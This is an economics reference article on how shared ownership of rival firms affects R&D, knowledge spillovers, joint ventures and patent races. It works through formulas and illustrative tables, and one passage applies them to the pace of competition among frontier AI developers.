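# Effects of common ownership on corporate R&D and innovation races

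## What common ownership is and how it could reach research decisions

Common ownership means that the same investors hold shares in two or more competing firms. An index fund, which buys shares in every company in a stock-market index, almost automatically becomes a common owner because most indexes contain several companies from the same industry. Economists have asked since the 1980s whether shared owners weaken competition between the firms they own. Much of the debate has been about prices, especially in airlines and banking. The effect on research and development (R&D) is harder to determine because one firm's discoveries can hurt or help its rivals. The question now also applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. If the same investors own parts of several such companies, they might slow the capability race, in which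 each company tries to build more capable models sooner. They might also speed up development by encouraging research pooling, where rivals share results, patents, equipment or staff instead of duplicating work.

At least one competition authority has applied the idea to research. When the European Commission reviewed the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont in 2017, it observed that several large agrochemical companies had many shareholders in common. It took this as a sign that the companies would compete less intensely to develop new crop-protection products (Vives, 2020, *Common ownership, market power, and innovation*).

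An investor who owns shares in two rival firms can lose money on a research project that is profitable for one of them. Suppose an investor owns 10% of firm A and 10% of its only rival, firm B. Firm A can spend $30 million on a project whose only effect on profits is to draw customers away from B, which moves $50 million of profit from B to A. (The figures in this and later worked examples are illustrations made for this reference.) A would gain $20 million, so someone who owned 10% of A alone would gain $2 million. The investor with both stakes would also lose $5 million on B, for a net loss of $3 million. The project moves profit between the firms without adding any, so this loss is the investor's 10% share of the $30 million spent. The investor would therefore prefer that A drop the project, though customers may want it to go ahead if it would give them a better product.

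Economists use the term "business stealing" for the part of an innovator's gain that comes from taking customers and profits from rivals. In the example, it accounts for the whole gain.

Another project also costs $30 million, but it cuts A's production costs by $25 million, and B's engineers learn enough from it to cut B's costs by $15 million. Firm A would lose $5 million, so it would reject the project if it considered only its own profit. The investor with 10% of each firm would lose $0.5 million on A but gain $1.5 million on B, and would want the project to go ahead. This project differs from the previous one in its knowledge spillover, β, which is the fraction of one firm's research effort that also benefits another firm without payment. It ranges from 0, where rivals learn nothing, to 1, where a dollar of A's research helps B as much as a dollar B spends itself. If the two firms are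 the same size and their sales don't change, β in this example is 15/25, or 0.6.

So the same shareholdings can give an investor reason to oppose one research project and support another. Most real projects have both effects, and the next section examines how large β must be before the second outweighs the first. The kind of research also matters. The cost-cutting project is an example of process innovation, which lowers the cost of an existing product. Product innovation creates a new product and can take the form of an innovation race, in which the first firm to succeed gets all or most of the reward.

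A firm can also hold shares in a rival, as the airline Ryanair did when it bought stock in Aer Lingus. This is called cross-ownership. The term "overlapping ownership" includes both common ownership and cross-ownership.

### The weight on a rival's profit

An investor's wishes matter to research only if they enter the firm's decisions. Economists express that possibility by changing what the firm tries to maximise. In place of its own profit alone, firm i maximises

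φᵢ = πᵢ + λ × (the sum of its rivals' profits),

where πᵢ is its own profit and λ, the profit weight, is how much the firm values one dollar of a rival's profit relative to one dollar of its own. At λ = 0 the firm is fully independent and ignores what it does to rivals. At λ = 1 it behaves as though it had merged with them. The idea is old: the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote in 1881 of a coefficient of "effective sympathy" between people, and λ is the same thing between firms.

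Under this objective, the customer-poaching project is worth 20 − 50λ (in millions of dollars) to firm A, so A goes ahead only if λ is below 0.4. The cost-cutting project is worth −5 + 15λ, so A goes ahead only if λ is above one third. An independent firm (λ = 0) therefore runs only the customer-poaching project, while a merged firm (λ = 1) runs only the cost-cutting one.

The usual assumption that firms maximise their own profit, and give no weight to a rival's, depends on their shareholders wanting them to do so. Vives points out that shareholders can all agree on this when firms are too small to influence prices. Once firms are large enough to affect each other, shareholders may disagree, because one who also owns the rival bears part of any harm to it. Rotemberg (1984), in *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance*, proposed that managers act on a weighted average of what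 their shareholders want. Gordon (1990), in *Do Publicly Traded Corporations Act in the Public Interest?*, objected to models in which shareholders care only about the return on their shares in one firm.

The version that most later work uses comes from Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*. They separated two things that a shareholding can bring: a claim on the firm's profits and a say in how managers run it. Each investor cares about the total profit on their portfolio, which is the sum, over all the firms they own, of stake times profit. The manager of firm A adds up these portfolio profits, counting each investor in proportion to that investor's control over A. Collecting the terms and dividing through by the coefficient on A's own profit leaves A's profit plus λ times B's, where

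λ = (sum over investors of control over A × stake in B) ÷ (sum over investors of control over A × stake in A).

An investor raises λ only if it has both some control over A and a financial stake in B, because either one alone adds nothing to the numerator.

### From shareholdings to a number

López and Vives (2016), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, worked out what this means in a simplified industry with I investors. Every firm has one main shareholder, and each investor also holds a stake α in every firm they do not control. A firm's main shareholder holds the remaining 1 − (I − 1)α, which is always larger than α.

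Suppose first that the outside stakes carry no votes. The manager then answers only to the main shareholder, and

λ = α / (1 − (I − 1)α).

In an example with two investors, the first owns 90% of firm A and 10% of firm B, and the second owns 10% of A and 90% of B. Firm A's manager maximises 0.9 times A's profit plus 0.1 times B's. Dividing by 0.9 gives λ, the weight on B's profit relative to A's, as 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

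Suppose instead that every investor has control in proportion to their shares. The formula becomes

λ = (2α(1 − (I − 1)α) + (I − 2)α²) / ((1 − (I − 1)α)² + (I − 1)α²).

In a two-investor example, the first investor owns 90% of firm A and 10% of firm B, and the second owns 10% of A and 90% of B. A's manager weights each investor's portfolio by that investor's share of the votes at A, which is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The first portfolio contributes 0.81 of A's profit and 0.09 of B's to the manager's objective, and the second contributes 0.01 of A's and 0.09 of B's. The totals are 0.82 of A's profit and 0.18 of B's, so λ, the weight on B's profit relative to A's, is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. This is about double the 0.11 that would apply if the first investor alone controlled A, because the second investor, whose money is mostly in B, now has a tenth of the votes at A.

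The table extends the illustration to larger stakes and includes cross-ownership. For cross-ownership among n firms, López and Vives derive λ = α / (1 − (n − 2)α), which equals α when there are two firms.

| Outside stake α (two firms, two investors) | λ, outside stakes without votes | λ, control in proportion to shares | λ, cross-ownership without votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
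| 20% | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Firm A drops the customer-poaching project once λ, the weight it puts on its rival's profits, passes 0.4. With a 20% stake, λ passes 0.4 under proportional control but not if the shares carry no votes, so the control rule alone determines whether the project goes ahead. The difference between owning a share of the profits and having a say in decisions will matter again for the investors in AI developers.

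Real share registers are much messier, and researchers who estimate λ from them have to assume a control rule. Vives reports an estimate, based on proportional control, that the average λ among the 1,500 largest US companies rose from about 0.35 in 1985 to about 0.70 in 2015. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed rule. If one fund owns 10% of both A and B, and the rest of each company belongs to 900 small shareholders with 0.1% each and no stake in the other firm, the general formula gives λ = 0.01/0.0109, or about 0.92. The small holders are so scattered that λ comes out close to its value for a full merger, even though the fund has only a tenth of the votes in each firm. The same caveat applies to the estimates for listed firms discussed later.

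### Whether shareholders influence managers

The main objection to this account is that fund managers rarely tell companies what research to do. Executives choose a firm's projects, staff below them decide much of the detail, and a chief executive may not know which rivals the firm's largest shareholders also own. Tzanaki, in *Varieties and Mechanisms of Common Ownership*, lists several related doubts. Institutional stakes are usually small and passive. Company law may also be an obstacle, because managers' fiduciary duties (legal obligations to act in the interests of those they serve) limit how far they can favour one group of owners. And economic theory does not firmly support the assumption that control rises in proportion to shares.

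Fund companies may also not care enough to try to influence the companies they own. *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership* (Hemphill and Kahan, 2020) reviews the ways shared owners might soften competition and concludes that most are either implausible or lack sufficient evidence. It argues that institutional investors have only weak incentives to raise the value of their portfolios, and so little reason to take serious legal or reputational risks to do it. According to *The Causal Mechanisms of Horizontal Shareholding* (Elhauge, 2019), some critics go further and say that studies finding an effect should be ignored, because investors would have no incentive to influence companies by any route. That conclusion is too strong. Doubt about how investors exert influence is a good reason to examine a correlation more closely, but it cannot show that the correlation is spurious.

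Common ownership could also influence a firm's decisions without anyone giving instructions or discussing competition. *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (Antón, Ederer and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal model in which this happens through managers' pay. Pay that rises steeply with the firm's performance encourages a chief executive to lower costs. Lower costs lead the firm to cut prices, which takes profit from rivals. An owner who also holds the rivals gains less from this than one who holds only the firm, and so has less reason to insist on steep incentives. The chief executive responds to the pay contract and need not know who the shareholders are. Middle managers, who set the prices, respond only to demand and costs.

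Antón and colleagues then looked for the flatter pay that their model predicts. They found that a chief executive's wealth was 10.5% less sensitive to the firm's performance at a firm at the 75th percentile of common ownership than at one at the 25th. This correlation could have other causes, so they also studied what happened when a competitor joined the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Funds that track the index then increase their holdings in the newcomer. A rival already in the index keeps the same shareholders, but some of them now own more of its competitor. Chief executives' pay at these rivals became less sensitive to performance after the competitor joined, and the effect grew gradually. There was no such change beforehand.

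This is good evidence that pay contracts respond to what a firm's shareholders own elsewhere, but weaker evidence about research. The effort in the model is close to process innovation, since it lowers production costs, but Antón and colleagues tested pay, not laboratory budgets. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US securities regulator, doubted that top managers' incentives influence the staff who set prices in a large company. This doubt applies less to the overall size of a research budget, which top managers can set themselves, than to the choice of individual projects.

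Common owners could also influence research decisions by staying silent. In what Hemphill and Kahan call selective omission, investors press a company for changes that would raise the value of their whole portfolio, but not for changes that would help the company mainly at its rivals' expense. For instance, a fund might support a research programme that several of its companies could learn from, but never urge any of them to outspend the others. This is the only mechanism that Hemphill and Kahan, who are otherwise sceptical, found both plausible for institutional investors and consistent with the evidence. It carries little legal risk. It is also very hard to observe, because a fund that stays quiet deliberately looks the same as one that is not paying attention.

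Neither route determines the value of λ. Flatter pay and a lack of pressure might weaken rivalry a little or a lot, and neither account implies that the formula for proportional control gives the right amount. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, whom Tzanaki quotes, note that any choice of control weights is in effect a model of how shareholders govern companies, and that theory offers "precious little guidance" on it. Daniel O'Brien, who helped to build the framework in 2000, has urged caution about how others use it. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, O'Brien and Waehrer (2018) judged the effects of minority shareholdings on competition "not well established" and called for more rigorous empirical work. Ederer and Tecu (2025) review later studies and find evidence of effects on prices, market entry, managers' incentives and innovation, but describe the results as still contested.

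A positive λ is therefore an assumption to be tested. Under the profit-weight objective, if shared owners influence research, a firm's R&D should change when its shareholders buy into a rival, even if the firm's own ownership stays the same. The direction should depend on whether the firm's research mostly helps that rival or mostly takes customers from it.

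## How knowledge spillovers decide whether shared owners raise R&D

A firm that gives weight to its rivals' profits wants to sell less, because each extra unit lowers the price its rivals receive. If its research also cuts its rivals' costs, it wants to do more research. These motives conflict because a firm that sells less saves less from a lower unit cost. In López and Vives's model of process innovation, which motive is stronger depends mainly on the knowledge spillover, β.

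### The model

In the model, n identical firms sell the same product at a single price p, which falls as total output rises. Each firm chooses output q and research x at the same time, so no firm can observe a rival's research before deciding how much to sell. A firm's unit cost c depends on its own research plus β times the research of each rival. If every firm does an amount x of research, each benefits from an effective amount Bx, where B = 1 + β(n − 1). Research costs each firm Γ(x). Every firm puts the same weight, λ, on its rivals' profits.

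Take output first. One more unit earns the firm its margin, p − c, but also lowers the market price by a small amount s. The firm loses s on each of the q units it already sells, and every rival loses the same on its own q units. The firm counts its own loss in full and each rival's loss at λ, so it stops expanding when

p − c = s × q × Λ, where Λ = 1 + λ(n − 1).

Λ runs from 1 for independent firms to n for merged ones. At given costs, a higher λ therefore means a wider margin and lower output. Λ/n is the Herfindahl index of market concentration, adjusted for shared ownership. For five independent firms, it is 0.2. If λ rises to 0.5, the index rises to 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 for two independent firms.

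For research, suppose one more unit of x cuts the firm's own unit cost by k. This saves k on each of its q units. It also saves every rival βk per unit, which the firm values at λ. The firm stops adding research when

k × q × τ = Γ′(x), where τ = 1 + λβ(n − 1)

and Γ′(x) is the cost of the last unit of research. With no spillovers τ equals 1 whatever λ is, so shared ownership adds no reason to do research. With β above 0, a higher λ raises τ and so raises research at any given level of output.

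### Two thresholds

The combined effect is easiest to see with straight-line demand, p = a − bQ, where Q is total output. Let unit cost start at c₀ and fall one for one with effective research, and let research cost γx²/2. The output condition becomes (a − c₀) + Bx = b(n + Λ)q, and the research condition becomes γx = τq. Solving the two together gives

x = (a − c₀) / [bγ(n + Λ)/τ − B]

q = (a − c₀) / [b(n + Λ) − Bτ/γ].

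In the formula for research, λ appears only in the ratio (n + Λ)/τ, which is (n + 1 + λ(n − 1)) / (1 + λβ(n − 1)). Research rises with λ if this ratio falls as λ increases, which happens when β is above the research threshold of 1/(n + 1). The threshold is 1/3 for two firms, 1/6 for five and 1/11 for ten. It falls as the number of firms grows because an independent firm then ignores the benefits of its research to more rivals, so a positive λ corrects a larger shortfall.

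Output rises with λ only if the cost savings outweigh the softer competition, which requires βB > bγ. The output threshold is the value of β above which this condition holds. The threshold is lower when research is cheap or when buyers respond strongly to price, because either makes bγ smaller. If bγ is n or more, no spillover is big enough for output to rise.

In this model, spillovers must always be higher for common ownership to raise output than for it to raise research. A higher λ widens the margin at any given output, so firms sell more only if their costs fall, and costs fall only if research rises. Common ownership that reduces research therefore also reduces output and harms customers, who may lose even when research rises.

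The table shows what happens when λ rises from 0 to 0.5 in an example with five firms, b = 1, γ = 2, a = 4 and c₀ = 3. The research threshold is 0.17 and the output threshold is 0.59. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay.

| Spillover β | Research per firm | Output per firm | Price | Consumer surplus | Industry profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
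| 0.1 | 0.094 → 0.084 | 0.189 → 0.140 | 3.06 → 3.30 | 0.445 → 0.244 | 0.133 → 0.257 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 → 0.200 | 0.222 → 0.200 | 2.89 → 3.00 | 0.617 → 0.500 | 0.185 → 0.400 |
| 0.8 | 0.128 → 0.512 | 0.256 → 0.394 | 2.72 → 2.03 | 0.822 → 1.938 | 0.247 → 1.015 |

At β = 0.5, research rises by 80% and unit cost falls from 2.67 to 2.40, but customers still pay more because the margin widens from 0.22 to 0.60. At β = 0.8, the margin widens more, from 0.26 to 1.18, yet the price falls by a quarter. Vives points out that margins and prices can move in opposite directions when spillovers are large. Finding wider margins under common ownership therefore isn't enough to show that customers are worse off.

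### When demand is curved

With curved demand, research rises with λ only if

β > 1 / (1 + n + δΛ).

δ measures the curvature of demand. It is zero when the demand curve is a straight line and negative when it is convex, so that the price falls steeply at low output and then levels off. A negative δ raises the threshold.

Firms facing convex demand pass more of any cost saving on to customers. In a market with two independent firms and straight-line demand, a $1 cost cut lowers the price by about $0.67. If a 1% price rise always loses 2% of sales (a constant elasticity of 2, which makes δ = −1.5), the price falls by $1.33. Firms that care about each other's profits have less reason to do research when the savings go to buyers. Convex demand also makes these firms cut output more sharply as λ rises, so research lowers the cost of fewer units.

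A higher λ makes the problem worse because it raises Λ, which increases the effect of a negative δ. In the two-firm market with an elasticity of 2, the research threshold is 0.67 at λ = 0 and 0.89 at λ = 0.25. It reaches 1 at λ = 1/3, and beyond that point more shared ownership cannot raise research at any spillover level. In general, this happens once δ is at or below −n/Λ. More shared ownership then also lowers output, whatever β is. Since Λ/n measures concentration, a more concentrated market reaches this point with less convexity.

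How large is β in practice? López and Vives cite an estimate by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen that a firm's stock of knowledge responds to another firm's research with an average sensitivity of 0.4 to 0.5. With straight-line demand the research threshold is never above 1/3, so an average industry would clear it. But the estimate concerns knowledge, not production costs, and it varies widely across industries. An average of 0.45 would also fall short of the threshold in the two-firm example with convex demand. (A later section considers what β might be between AI developers.)

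### Who gains

Industry profit rises in every row of the table, and López and Vives prove that profit per firm increases with λ at any level of spillovers. The gain comes from higher prices when spillovers are low and from lower costs when they are high, so higher profits under common ownership are not evidence that it makes firms more efficient.

Consumers gain only when output rises. Total surplus, which adds industry profit to consumer surplus, can rise at lower spillovers because shareholders may gain more than buyers lose. In the five-firm illustration, some shared ownership starts to raise total surplus at β = 0.33, but consumers gain only above 0.59. At β = 0.5, moving λ from 0 to 0.5 raises profits by 0.215 and lowers consumer surplus by 0.117. Total surplus is then highest at λ = 0.58, while consumer surplus is highest at λ = 0. Most competition authorities follow a consumer standard,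 so they should be stricter about shared ownership than total surplus would suggest.

The two thresholds can be far apart. In one of López and Vives's simulations, with six firms and linear demand, they are 0.40 and 0.91. In another, with constant-elasticity demand and β = 0.8, total surplus is highest without shared ownership when there are fewer than five firms. The number of firms matters because firms in concentrated markets have more room to raise prices, and the research shortfall there is smaller.

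In the straight-line model, the output threshold does not depend on λ, so consumers do best with either no shared ownership or a complete merger, never with anything in between. At β = 0.8, they do best if all five firms merge into a monopoly. This result shouldn't guide policy, because unit cost in the illustration would reach zero at λ of about 0.65, well before a merger, and the formulas do not apply beyond that point. With constant-elasticity demand, López and Vives find that λ = 1 is never best.

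### Research that rivals can see

Firms usually do research before they sell the resulting product. If rivals can observe that research, it can influence how much they sell. López and Vives solve a two-stage version in which firms first commit to research and then choose output.

A firm with lower costs sells more, which leads its rivals to sell less. Spillovers have the opposite effect because they lower the rivals' costs too. With linear demand, one firm's research reduces its rivals' output if β is below (1 + λ)/2 and increases it if β is above. Below that threshold, firms do more research than they would if they chose research and output at the same time, because it makes rivals produce less; above it, they do less, to avoid strengthening their rivals.

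López and Vives conclude that their results largely survive this change, though the thresholds move. Shared ownership becomes more attractive when spillovers are high, because it offsets firms' tendency to hold back on research. The best λ for consumers can now be higher than the best λ for total surplus, because firms may overspend on research. That spending lowers prices for buyers but costs shareholders more than it is worth.

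The prediction that research falls when spillovers are low is less robust. With two firms, linear demand, b = 1, γ = 2, a − c₀ = 1 and no spillovers, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cuts research per firm from 0.200 to 0.167 if the firms choose research and output together. If they commit to research first, the same increase in λ raises each firm's research from 0.286 to 0.307 and cuts its output from 0.429 to 0.373. A rival that cares about the researching firm's profit reduces its own output more when that firm's costs fall, because moving sales to the lower-cost producer raises their combined profit. This makes research more rewarding even though the rival learns nothing from it. So a rise in R&D after common ownership increases would not prove that knowledge spillovers caused it.

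Vives notes that research often comes before sales without having this kind of influence, because rivals may not see the effort, and that there is little evidence for the influence. The simultaneous version is therefore a reasonable starting point, but its prediction for low spillovers depends on what rivals can see.

### Competition on price

López and Vives find the same pattern in a version of their model where firms sell differentiated products and set prices. When spillovers are low, a higher λ reduces research and raises prices. At intermediate levels it raises both, and at high levels it raises research and lowers prices.

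In this version, the effect of shared ownership also depends on how similar the products are. If they are unrelated, a firm cannot take customers from the others, so λ gives it no reason to raise its price, and any positive spillover makes shared ownership beneficial. If the products are almost identical, price competition is so strong that a higher λ barely widens margins, and the research benefit again outweighs the harm from higher prices. With linear demand, the case for shared ownership is weakest between these extremes. This pattern depends on the form of demand. In the constant-elasticity version, the thresholds only fall as products become closer substitutes.

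When rivals can observe research before setting prices, firms tend to underinvest because lower costs at one firm lead the others to cut their prices, which reduces the reward for research. López and Vives find this at every level of spillovers in both demand systems they examine. The tendency to overinvest when spillovers are low therefore arises when firms compete on quantity rather than price.

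### Cooperating on research alone

Firms can also coordinate research without shared owners. In a research joint venture, they agree on some or all of their research but still compete for customers. The standard model comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). Two firms face linear demand and research costs that rise with the square of x, and they choose research before output.

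D'Aspremont and Jacquemin compared firms that set research separately with firms that set it to maximise their joint profit. Cooperation raises both research and output if the spillover rate β is above 0.5 and lowers both if it is below. At 0.5, the benefit a rival gets from its own cost saving equals the harm it suffers from facing a lower-cost competitor. One firm's research then has no net effect on the other's profit, so cooperation doesn't change research or output.

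They also considered full collusion, in which the firms coordinate output as well. The table shows an example with β = 0.8, b = 1, γ = 2 and a − c₀ = 1.

| Arrangement between two firms | Research per firm | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.175 | 0.88 |
| Cooperation on research only | 0.313 | 1.04 |
| Full collusion | 0.378 | 0.84 |

Under full collusion, firms do the most research because they keep more of the gains from it when they don't compete for customers, but they also produce the least. Common ownership has elements of both arrangements because a positive λ affects both research and output.

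The ranking changes when spillovers are low (β of 0.4 or less). Independent firms then do more research than firms that cooperate on research alone, and at least as much as firms that collude fully. In the original article, full collusion still ranked above independence for research at low spillovers, but d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected this in an erratum.

The joint-venture threshold of 0.5 is not directly comparable with López and Vives's research threshold of 1/3 for two firms with shared ownership, because the two figures assume different timing. Leahy and Neary (1997), in *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, separated the effect of cooperation from the effect of committing to research first. When firms choose research and output together, cooperation on research raises both at any β above zero. A threshold appears only when firms use research to influence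 their rivals' later decisions. With the same simultaneous timing, shared ownership therefore needs larger spillovers than a joint venture to do good.

This happens because firms also put weight on rivals' profits when they choose output. In the five-firm illustration with β = 0.1, if λ = 0.5 applied only to research, research per firm would rise from 0.094 to 0.116 and output slightly, from 0.189 to 0.194. When the same weight also applies to output, research falls to 0.084 and output to 0.140. Shared owners could avoid this loss if they could encourage joint research while leaving the firms to compete for customers. López and Vives's model does not allow that, because a single λ governs both choices.

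Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that firms in a joint venture that share their research but set their budgets independently make less technological progress and charge higher prices than firms that work separately. Each firm can rely on the others' results, so each has too little reason to pay for its own research. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) reports that the earlier work also showed that prices are lower and profits higher when all firms both share results and coordinate their spending than when they do only one. Shared owners who persuaded firms to exchange results without coordinating their budgets could therefore reduce research.

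Leahy and Neary doubt that governments need to encourage research cooperation, because firms always profit from it and so have reason to arrange it themselves. In their simulations with high spillovers and research chosen first, cooperation also raised total welfare only slightly above its level under a cartel. Research partners may also stop competing on sales. Sovinsky and Helland report results consistent with research joint ventures helping firms collude. If cooperation on research spreads to prices or output, a joint venture starts to resemble shared ownership with a high λ and loses its advantage over it.

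### Identical firms and fixed ownership

The thresholds assume that every firm gives its rivals the same weight. Shareholdings are often uneven, though, and an investor may control one firm and hold non-voting shares in another. Suppose two firms face linear demand, with b = 1, γ = 2, a − c₀ = 1 and β = 0.5, and each chooses its research and output simultaneously. If λ rises from 0 to 0.5 for both firms, research per firm rises from 0.222 to 0.244, as expected when the spillover exceeds 1/3. If λ rises to 0.5 only for firm A, A's research falls to 0.190 and B's rises to 0.286.

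Firm A has more reason to do research that benefits firm B, but it also gives up sales to B. The lost sales matter more, so A does less research. B sells more, so it gains more from lowering its unit cost and does more research. Total research rises from 0.444 to 0.476. Data on A alone would wrongly suggest that common ownership reduces research in this industry. A later version of the model lets λ and β differ between pairs of firms, and the main test on listed US companies uses that version.

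The assumption of symmetry is also hard to defend at high values of λ. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin observe that fully colluding firms could earn more by doing unequal amounts of research and having only the firm with lower costs produce. An owner of both companies might prefer to close one laboratory, an outcome that a model of identical firms leaves out.

The model also takes β as given. The 1990 erratum suggests that β should depend on the firms' choices, since basic research spreads more easily than applied development and contracts can determine how much partners share. If common owners encourage firms to exchange results, λ and β would rise together. In López and Vives's examples, a given increase in λ raises research more when β is larger, so a model that holds β fixed may understate the benefit. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether shared owners spread knowledge.

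The model also treats ownership as fixed. But profits in the model rise with λ at every level of spillovers, so investors would want larger stakes in rival firms whether or not customers benefit. They may also buy into an industry because they expect its research to grow. Common ownership and R&D would then rise together without one causing the other. Vives lists unequal firms and the choice of ownership among the problems theory still has to solve.

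Vives nevertheless makes testable predictions. Common ownership should go with more R&D in industries with high spillovers and low concentration, and the effect should grow with spillovers. López and Vives add that a regression across all industries might show no effect, because increases in some could cancel decreases in others. A convincing test therefore has to measure spillovers as well as shareholdings. It also has to use changes in ownership that are unrelated to the firms' research prospects.

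## Research contests with one prize

Unlike cost-cutting research, some research pays off only for the firm that finishes first. If two companies seek the same patentable drug, one gets the patent and the other may get nothing from years of spending. Much of the winner's gain then comes at the loser's expense, so investors who own shares in both have more reason to want less research.

### The patent race

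Economists usually model such a contest as a patent race, following Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980). Two firms look for a discovery that is worth V to whoever makes it first and nothing to the other. Each firm chooses a success rate h, its chance per unit of time of making the discovery if nobody has made it yet. A firm working alone at a rate of 0.5 a year would need two years on average. In Lee and Wilde's version, each firm pays a running cost c(h) until one of them succeeds. In Loury's version, which *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) also sets out, each firm pays a single sum at the start. In both versions, a firm's chance of winning is its own success rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates.

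With running costs and a discount rate of r, the race is worth

(h₁V − c(h₁)) / (r + h₁ + h₂)

to firm 1. The top line is its expected gain per unit of time. Both success rates appear in the bottom line because either firm's success ends the race. If firm 2 speeds up, firm 1's value falls, and an independent firm 2 ignores that loss.

Now let each firm put a weight of λ on its rival's profit. Firm 1 maximises

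[h₁V − c(h₁) + λ(h₂V − c(h₂))] / (r + h₁ + h₂).

Setting the derivative with respect to h₁ to zero, and then giving both firms the same h, leads to

(V − c′(h))(r + 2h) = (1 + λ)(hV − c(h)),

where c′(h) is the cost of a little more speed. Dividing both sides by r + 2h makes the condition easier to read. The left side becomes V − c′(h), the prize minus the cost of the extra speed. The right side becomes 1 + λ times the value of still being in the race. A firm that finishes sooner gives up its own place in the race and also ends its rival's, and it counts the rival's loss at λ. A higher λ therefore makes both firms slow down.

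The table gives an illustration with V = 1, c(h) = h²/2 and r = 0.1.

| Profit weight λ | Success rate per firm, h | Expected time to discovery | Expected research spending, both firms | Combined value of the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Two merged firms take about two and a half times as long to succeed as two independent ones and spend about 60% less. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on the discount rate, r. If r is 1 instead of 0.1, a merger cuts each firm's success rate, h, only from 0.82 to 0.62. Common ownership also lowers h when firms make a single upfront payment, as in Loury's model. With the other assumptions as in the table, h then falls from 0.50 at λ = 0 to 0.43 at λ = 0.3 and 0.26 at λ = 1.

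### Races under joint control

Recent models of races compare independent firms with joint control and leave out the partial weights in between. *Distributional Competition* (2026) drops the assumption of a constant success rate and lets each firm choose any probability distribution over discovery dates, at a cost. Breakthroughs still come earlier than they would under a planner who chose one distribution for all the firms. The tendency to race too fast, by that standard, therefore does not depend on the simple formula above.

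Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI developers that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when the developers race and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The numbers are illustrative, since Gan took the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed from a published scenario.

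Gan's model has no shared owners, but they are easy to add. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, 0.25 points is enough. Business stealing accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points, because a developer that arrives early takes its rivals' chances of the prize. A positive λ removes a share λ of that motive and also makes each developer count more of the risk it imposes on the others. In an extension made for this report, the required cut falls to 3.75 points at λ = 0.3 and 2.25 at λ = 0.5. Moderate weights would close more than half of the gap between racing and joint control, provided all three developers had them.

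All these calculations assume that no competitor is ahead. This must be true in the standard patent race, because past work doesn't bring a firm any closer to success. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is hardly a race, since nobody can pull ahead. In their first model, a firm's success rate rises with its experience. They assume that one firm alone would profit from the research but that two would lose money if both kept going to the end. If one firm has even a tiny head start, the other quits at once, because both know that the leader will reach the point of breaking even first and will stay in from then on.

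The follower may keep going if it has a chance to overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues get this result by splitting research into two stages, so that the firm behind can still finish the first stage sooner. Shared owners would matter most in these closer contests. A follower that gives weight to the leader's profit has an extra reason to quit, because its departure makes the leader's position more valuable. Where the follower would have quit anyway, λ has no rivalry left to weaken. (Races over when to enter a market, where the timing itself is the choice, come in the next section.)

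### When both firms can succeed

Patent race models assume one winner, but for many new products, two firms can both succeed and then compete for buyers. Stenbacka and Van Moer (2022), in *Overlapping Ownership and Product Innovation*, studied this case in a model without knowledge spillovers. Two firms invest in research, and each succeeds with a probability p that depends on its spending. A firm that succeeds alone earns the monopoly profit, set to 1. If both succeed, each earns θ, the duopoly profit as a share of the monopoly profit. θ can rise with λ because firms that care about each other's profits compete less hard once both have a product.

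Consider what success is worth to firm A. If B fails, A gains 1. If B succeeds, A gains θ, but B's profit drops from 1 to θ, and A counts that loss at λ. Averaging over B's chances gives

1 − p(1 + λ)(1 − θ(λ)).

Each firm invests until the gain from a slightly higher p equals its cost. Research therefore falls with λ when (1 + λ)(1 − θ(λ)) rises. The first factor grows with λ because shared owners also bear the loss when one firm ends its rival's monopoly. The second shrinks if a higher λ softens later competition, which makes success worth more. In a patent race, the loser gets nothing regardless of λ, so only the first effect remains.

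Which effect is larger depends on how the firms compete after the research. Suppose the cost of research is p²/2. If the firms sell identical products and compete on quantity (Cournot competition) with linear demand, θ = 4(1 + λ)/(3 + λ)². This rises only from 0.44 to 0.50 as λ goes from 0 to 1, too little to offset the reluctance to spoil a monopoly. Stenbacka and Van Moer prove that in this case research falls as λ rises, at every level of λ.

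The other case is the Hotelling model, in which two differentiated products sit at opposite ends of a line and buyers are spread between them. Each buyer values a product at 1, minus a loss that grows with the distance between the buyer and the product. In the table, that loss is 0.3 for a buyer at the opposite end of the line from the product.

| λ | Identical products: θ | Identical products: p | Differentiated products: θ | Differentiated products: p | Differentiated products: price if both succeed |
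|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

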